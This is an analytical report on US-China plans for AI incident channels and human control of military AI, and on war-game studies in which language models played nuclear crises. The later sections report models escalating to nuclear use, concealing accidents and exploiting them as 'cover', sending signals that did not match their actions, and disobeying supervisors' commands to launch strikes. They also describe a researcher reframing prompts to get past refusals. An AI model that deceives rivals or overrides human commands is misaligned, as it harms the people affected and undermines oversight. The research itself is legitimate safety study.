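In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zhao had suggested five months earlier that Chinese leaders might accept such a principle first, and that their acceptance would encourage their officials to discuss how to carry it out. The principle still allows AI in the systems around that decision. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

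A year later, after meeting China's defence minister, Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called this a ritual unlikely to have much practical effect.

The next step was Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. American and Chinese teams had held talks on AI shortly beforehand (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. Each government then published its own account of the results. The Chinese wording below comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the American wording from a White House fact sheet quoted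 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two governments probably meant the same thing despite their different wording. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and an official who read the American text that way might not report a stray drone running simple image-recognition software.

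The Chinese text also says that the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says both governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it attributes the memorandum plan to the Chinese statement.

Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American readout, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), says they discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times (2026), mentions neither and focuses on the overall relationship. It says the officials discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, strengthen communication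 and avoid miscalculation. Neither account mentions a signed memorandum.

Negotiators were still working on the memorandum in mid-November and hoped to finish before the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Profile, a Russian magazine. Disagreements within the American administration had slowed progress, according to the report, so Beijing's reluctance is not the only obstacle. There is no public evidence that the two militaries have signed the memorandum since.

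### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding, all from the same interview:

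- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

If a general orders an attack by 200 drones and each drone then picks its own target, the third version allows the attack because a person launched the operation, but the first seems to forbid it. A single drone firing at a coastguard ship might not count as a major action, even though it could start a war.

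The report relies on Bessent's account and includes no Chinese confirmation. It is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed the understanding elsewhere, or whether a written text exists. Without a written text, each government can interpret the understanding to suit its own weapons. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, had warned in September that both countries might use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy. He wanted them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control".

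### What an AI incident channel needs

Bessent described the AI channel in a speech on 10 November as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Few other details are public. A working channel would need at least five things.

| Requirement | A possible version | What is public |
|---|---|---|
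| Threshold for reporting | An armed system fires without an order, or approaches the other side's forces while out of contact | Warnings should concern "serious" incidents, which neither government has publicly defined |
| Staff on duty | A bilingual desk, open day and night, that can reach drone operators and AI companies | Nothing about who will staff it |
| Message form | Fixed fields in both languages for position, weapons, cause and action taken | Apparently nothing |
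| Authority to reply | Duty officers may acknowledge a message at once, with a deadline for a fuller answer | Nothing about what happens after an alert |
| Regular drills | Unannounced tests every month, with response times recorded | Apparently nothing |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted the gaps in staffing and procedure on 17 November. The governments may have settled some of these matters privately, but a secret agreement would help only if the officers on duty knew the threshold and the procedure before an accident.

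The threshold for sending a message must be high enough to keep messages infrequent. Suppose the United States operated 5,000 drones, and each lost its radio link once every 100 days. If American staff reported every lost link, they would send 50 messages a day, and the Chinese staff would soon stop reading them carefully. If only one lost link in 500 involved an armed drone near Chinese forces, and the Americans reported only those, they would send one message every ten days. Both desks could manage that number, and it would be enough to keep them in practice.

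The definition must also specify whether misuse counts. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A rule limited to malfunctions would not cover such a case, because the model may do what the hacker wants.

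It is unclear who is responsible for the channel. The same article reported that Bessent would lead the American side of the AI talks, but a Treasury official has no direct line to a drone's operators. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, while the military handles its own crisis links. As a result, a military AI accident may not be covered by either the AI channel or the unfinished military memorandum. The two governments could prevent this by connecting the officials responsible for AI directly to the military command centres.

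Giving Chinese officers the authority to respond is harder, given the reasons for Beijing's silence. Ruhl proposes a text link that lets staff acknowledge a message without formally replying. If Chinese leaders approved the wording of the acknowledgement in advance, a duty officer could send it without making a political decision or inviting an accusation of disloyalty. Officers can also read a text message even if Beijing has forbidden them to reply, whereas an unanswered telephone call conveys nothing.

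Warnings of imminent collisions in orbit are a useful precedent. The American centre that tracks satellites can send them to its Chinese counterpart without going through embassies or the foreign ministry. These warnings are narrow and technical, and rarely require either government to admit fault, so they are much less embarrassing than a message about a stray drone would be.

### A stray drone, minute by minute

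Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The invented timeline below adds a missile to this scenario and assumes that the two countries have a channel with all five features.

| Minute | At sea | On the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An armed American drone loses contact and turns towards a Chinese coastguard ship | |
| 3 | Its operators order it to return, but it does not respond | They alert the American desk |
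| 5 | | The Americans report one armed drone out of control, give its position and heading, and say China may shoot it down |
| 6 | | The Chinese desk acknowledges the message and forwards it to the regional command |
| 9 | The drone fires one missile, which hits the ship | |
| 11 | The Americans recall the rest of the swarm | They report that nobody ordered the shot and that the other drones are turning back |
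| 14 | A Chinese warship destroys the drone, and its radar confirms that the others are leaving | The Chinese desk acknowledges the second message |
| 120 | Both navies keep their ships apart | Beijing protests and asks for the drone's records |

The first message gives the Chinese forces four minutes to warn the coastguard crew or destroy the drone. That may not be enough time to save the ship, but the commander who sees the missile hit will know that the Americans reported a fault before it was fired. The report is more credible because an attacker would be unlikely to give four minutes' warning and permission to destroy the drone.

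Under the 48-hour procedure, the first message would only begin a request to talk. Beijing could answer nearly two days after the missile hit and still be within the rules. By then the Chinese commander would have had to decide, without having received an explanation, whether to fire on the ship that launched the drone.

The American side could also delay or withhold its report. At minute 5 nobody knows whether the cause is a software fault, a broken radio or a hacker, and a cautious officer may want to find out before reporting. He may also hesitate to tell China where to find a secret drone, since a Chinese ship has seized an American drone before. The form should therefore let him list the cause as unknown, and his orders should require him to report. Jiang's version of the hotline would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

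A drone that disarmed its missiles whenever it lost contact could not have fired at minute 9, unless the disarming mechanism also failed.

### Can the other side believe it?

A Chinese commander might well doubt an American message sent after the missile hit. Suppose he first thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate, and that the Americans would report a malfunction after 90% of real accidents and falsely report one after 60% of deliberate attacks. The message alone would lower his estimate only to 14% (0.12 ÷ 0.84).

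Suppose the Americans also recall the other drones. They would send the message and turn the swarm around after 90% of accidents, but after only 10% of deliberate attacks, because an attacker usually wants to continue. If the commander sees both, his estimate of the probability that the strike was deliberate falls to about 3% (0.02 ÷ 0.74). He knows from the message what to look for, but most of his reassurance comes from seeing the drones turn around on his own radar. The recall is least reassuring when the other government may have wanted to hit one ship and then stop.

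A channel also makes silence more alarming. With the same numbers, the commander's suspicion rises from 20% to 50% if no message comes, because the Americans would stay silent after 40% of attacks but only 10% of accidents. A broken circuit or a hesitant officer could therefore make an accident look like an attack. Regular drills and a backup circuit would make this less likely.

A stronger objection is that Beijing may not answer. Ruhl replies that its habit of ignoring calls is a reason to put more effort into hotlines, because Washington and Moscow learned from the Cuban missile crisis to use theirs. But the American and Chinese presidents have had a link since 1998 without getting into the habit of using it. A text channel would still be worth having if Beijing read every message and answered none, although the Americans could not be sure that a message had reached anyone who could hold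 fire.

### Rules for drones that meet at sea

Governments can use a hotline to explain an incident after it has begun. The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, suggested trying to prevent incidents as well, through an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. CNAS developed the idea with money from a fund that Ruhl manages. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US-China competition.

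The best rules for such an agreement would concern behaviour that the other side can see. For example, armed drones might have to stay five kilometres from the other country's crewed ships. Engineers could build this limit into a simple monitor on the drone, and both navies could check it by radar. By contrast, neither navy could tell from outside whether a person had approved each of the other's shots. A distance rule is also less vulnerable to deception, because a drone two kilometres from a ship has broken the rule whatever its owner says. The ship's crew then has a reason to act before the drone fires.

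The 1972 rules also relied on signals between captains. A drone would need to broadcast a standard signal that it had lost contact, and to recognise a signal to turn away. An enemy could imitate either signal, so crews would still need to watch the drone's movements.

Distance rules do not cover software that breaks into computer networks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would go further and forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also fears that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The victim of a cyberattack could not easily tell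 whether a person had ordered it, so these limits would depend heavily on trust. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Ruhl also suggests an agreement like the US-Soviet one of 1971, which covered accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. His AI version could require each country to announce major training runs for new models and the deployment of new AI-enabled weapons. China seems unlikely to agree to these announcements. Wu Riqiang, of Tsinghua University, says China puts its ability to retaliate and strict secrecy ahead of reassurance. The United States would also be reluctant to announce when a new weapon was ready. Accident reports would reveal less, and each side would have an immediate reason to want them from the other.

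In 2014, China and the United States accepted non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Officers from both militaries reviewed those rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and discussed topics for their 2027 working group, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They could add drones to the rules at these meetings, which would probably be easier than negotiating a new agreement. A minimum distance for armed drones would be a sensible first item. Beijing may object that rules for drones would make American patrols near China look legitimate, but it did accept the 2014 rules for ships and aircraft.

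## Simulated crises with AI and human players

Governments have little experience with AI weapons accidents, so researchers use war games to study how a crisis involving them might unfold. In a game that RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), people played governments whose forces included many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

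In a war game, players make decisions in an invented conflict while organisers apply the rules and work out the results. A single game can show how a war might start, as RAND's did, but not how likely that is. The organisers choose the scenario, the moves and what counts as winning, and the players know that nobody will die. Repeating a game with one thing changed gives stronger evidence, because it shows how that change affects decisions in the game.

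Experts' time is expensive, so few teams can run a game hundreds of times with people. Language models can play that often, but their games are evidence about people only if the models make decisions the way people do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use.

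### Early games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model ran all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and could send public or private messages. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

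All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario began peacefully. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. The model also escalated, but simple changes reduced this. When the researchers told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%.

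Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten simulations per setting are limited evidence for that conclusion. The game also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and a country that gave in to every threat would also have had a low escalation score. Still, the result shows that some of the escalation came from the settings and the wording of the prompt.

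Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon against a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. The organisers randomly varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second round, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, killing or injuring Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game by simulating whole teams.

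Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. If neither factor matters, warning leaders that a weapon is unreliable may not make them more careful with it. But 48 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon find targets, but all three models were also more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities. The first priority was to protect American lives, but another was to avoid escalation. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The simulated team discussions had a "farcical harmony".

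All the models in these early games are now out of date, so the results do not describe current systems.

### The rules of Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed of the newer experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. One country had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

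Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions described in words, each with a numerical value hidden from them.

| Hidden value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
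| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear warnings, including a test explosion |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear attack short of all-out nuclear war |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

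The side with the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

Actions valued at 125 or above also carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

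### How often did the models go nuclear?

Each model took part in 14 games, counting its game against itself twice. The table gives the share in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

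Payne reports tactical nuclear use, which he defines as any action at 450 or above, in 95% of the games. But the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game in which a model only threatened to destroy cities would also count. The share of games with an actual nuclear attack may therefore be lower.

The publicity added to the confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline, but its text quotes Payne applying it to nuclear use. A critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model chose actions at 450 or above at most 11% of the time.

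The critic mainly objects to the accident rule. Three games included an all-out nuclear attack, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the value for an all-out attack. Accidents in the game could only escalate an action, whereas a real malfunction might also delay or stop an attack. Accidents were also common, occurring in 18 of the 21 games in Payne's tournament. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one. The critic is right that these two nuclear wars are poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 would choose, but GPT-5.2 did choose 725, which is already a series of nuclear strikes.

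No model chose any of the eight concessions, including the symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Models sometimes became less violent, but rarely because of threats. Rivals responded to the 268 nuclear-level actions with a lower action only 25% of the time.

The scoring partly explains this. Under the rules, a concession lost territory and earned no credit for benefits such as lives saved or trade restored. A threat to destroy cities earned little territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one first. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. The models read in one that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that backing down would look like weakness.

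Whether escalation is a player's best choice can depend on how heavily nuclear war is penalized. In a made-up example, a player who is behind has a 5% chance of winning if it holds back. If it escalates, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war. If a win is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, escalating has four times the expected value of holding back (0.20 against 0.05). If a nuclear war instead counts as −100, escalating is worth 0.20 − 50 = −49.8, and holding back is far better.

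GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But the deadline may not be the cause, because those scenarios also included a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government.

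These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the thinking time. A player could escalate on the final turn without facing a reply, which creates a different pressure from having seven minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine.

### One model, four different answers

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 invented situations, half of them crises that might escalate. The team, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

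In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would win the contest immediately, and the other country could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, but did not mention civilians.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
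|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One piece of advice to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, without a deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear rival | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, with certain victory and no retaliation | 100% of runs in English |

Payne's figures again include threats at 850 and 950. They also count games rather than individual answers, which gives higher rates. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The differences are still too large for the counting method alone to explain.

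Touchent's other results also depended heavily on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none when it was winning or level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in the evenly balanced scenario when the prompt was in English, but in only 17% when it was in Japanese. Touchent presented the choice as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly. The launch rates therefore describe how models behave after the researcher has found a way round their refusals.

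*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. Prompts that emphasised coercion made all eight models escalate more, and prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. But in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by at most eight percentage points. Changing the country had a bigger effect. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies.

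These experiments show that an army cannot rely on testing the model alone. It would need to test the whole system its officers will use, with the same instructions, documents and list of options. The experiments do not establish that any model has a fixed tendency to start a nuclear war.

### Accidents that nobody explained

Payne's simulations included 46 turns in which an accident escalated the crisis. Each time, the model responsible had information that the escalation was unintended and was prompted to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models looked for ways to exploit them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

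The models had little reason to be honest about accidents, because an accident usually gained them territory and a rival could not check an admission. Rivals also had good reason to doubt admissions, since only half of Gemini's signals and about three-quarters of Claude's and GPT-5.2's matched their actions. A model could have backed up an admission by choosing a milder action on the next turn, as a navy might recall its other drones, but it would have lost territory. The two accidents that caused all-out nuclear attacks also ended their games, so the models had no next turn in which to explain.

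Timing was also a problem because each side learned the other's signal only after both had acted. A signal therefore could not prevent a clash on the same turn, the way an early warning about a stray drone might.

In the earlier simulations by Rivera and colleagues, the models could send unlimited messages and still escalated. Because every simulation allowed messages, the results can't show whether the models would have escalated more without them.

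These games also provide little evidence on human approval. In the experts' game, the president used the AI weapon regardless of what his advisers recommended. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in simulations. A model may disregard a command in its prompt, so human approval needs to be enforced by a physical lock.

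### The missing experiment

None of these experiments appears to have run the same crisis with and without a working channel, which would be the most direct way to learn whether a channel helps. Two teams of officers could face each other after one side's weapon fires by mistake. The organisers would randomly decide four things:

- whether the teams have a text link;
- whether an umpire guarantees that official statements are true;
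- whether a person must approve each shot;
- whether the teams have three minutes or 30 for each decision.

In some games, the "accident" should be a deliberate attack. Otherwise, a team that believed every message would always be right, and the link would look more useful than it is. Random assignment would also avoid a problem with the history of the Washington-Moscow hotline, whose users chose when to write in 1967 and 1973.

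If 40% of games without a link end in war and a link halves that share, the experiment's organisers would need about 80 games with the link and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could test the other three conditions in the same 160 games by spreading each condition evenly across them. With teams the size of those in the Taiwan game, they would need about 1,400 people, nearly seven times as many as took part in that game. Language models could play first to find the settings that seem to matter most, and people could then play a smaller set of games.

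### Advice under time pressure

A fair objection to games like Payne's is that no military proposes to put a language model in charge of a nuclear power. Armed forces mainly use these models to summarise information and suggest options. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models may also be more measured as analysts than as players. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models assessed a real crisis in the Middle East without defaulting to alarm. Their assessments often included the risk that a stray missile might draw in an ally by accident.

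Rivera and colleagues reply that people may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. The survey experiment on automation bias supports this worry, though its participants were identifying aircraft, not managing a crisis. A leader with only a few minutes to decide would have little time to ask where a recommendation came from. But none of these war games compared human leaders' decisions with and without a model's advice, so they don't measure how much the advice would change decisions.

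Inconsistent advice is dangerous even if leaders think carefully. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat one time in five, and five offices in the same government each ask it once, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one office gets that suggestion. An official who already favours a threat could then present the threat as the computer's advice.

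The list of options also matters. The benchmark's options did not include private signalling, consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A leader in a hurry may choose from whatever list the staff and their software provide. A simple precaution would be to include contacting the other side on every such list, with the number to call.
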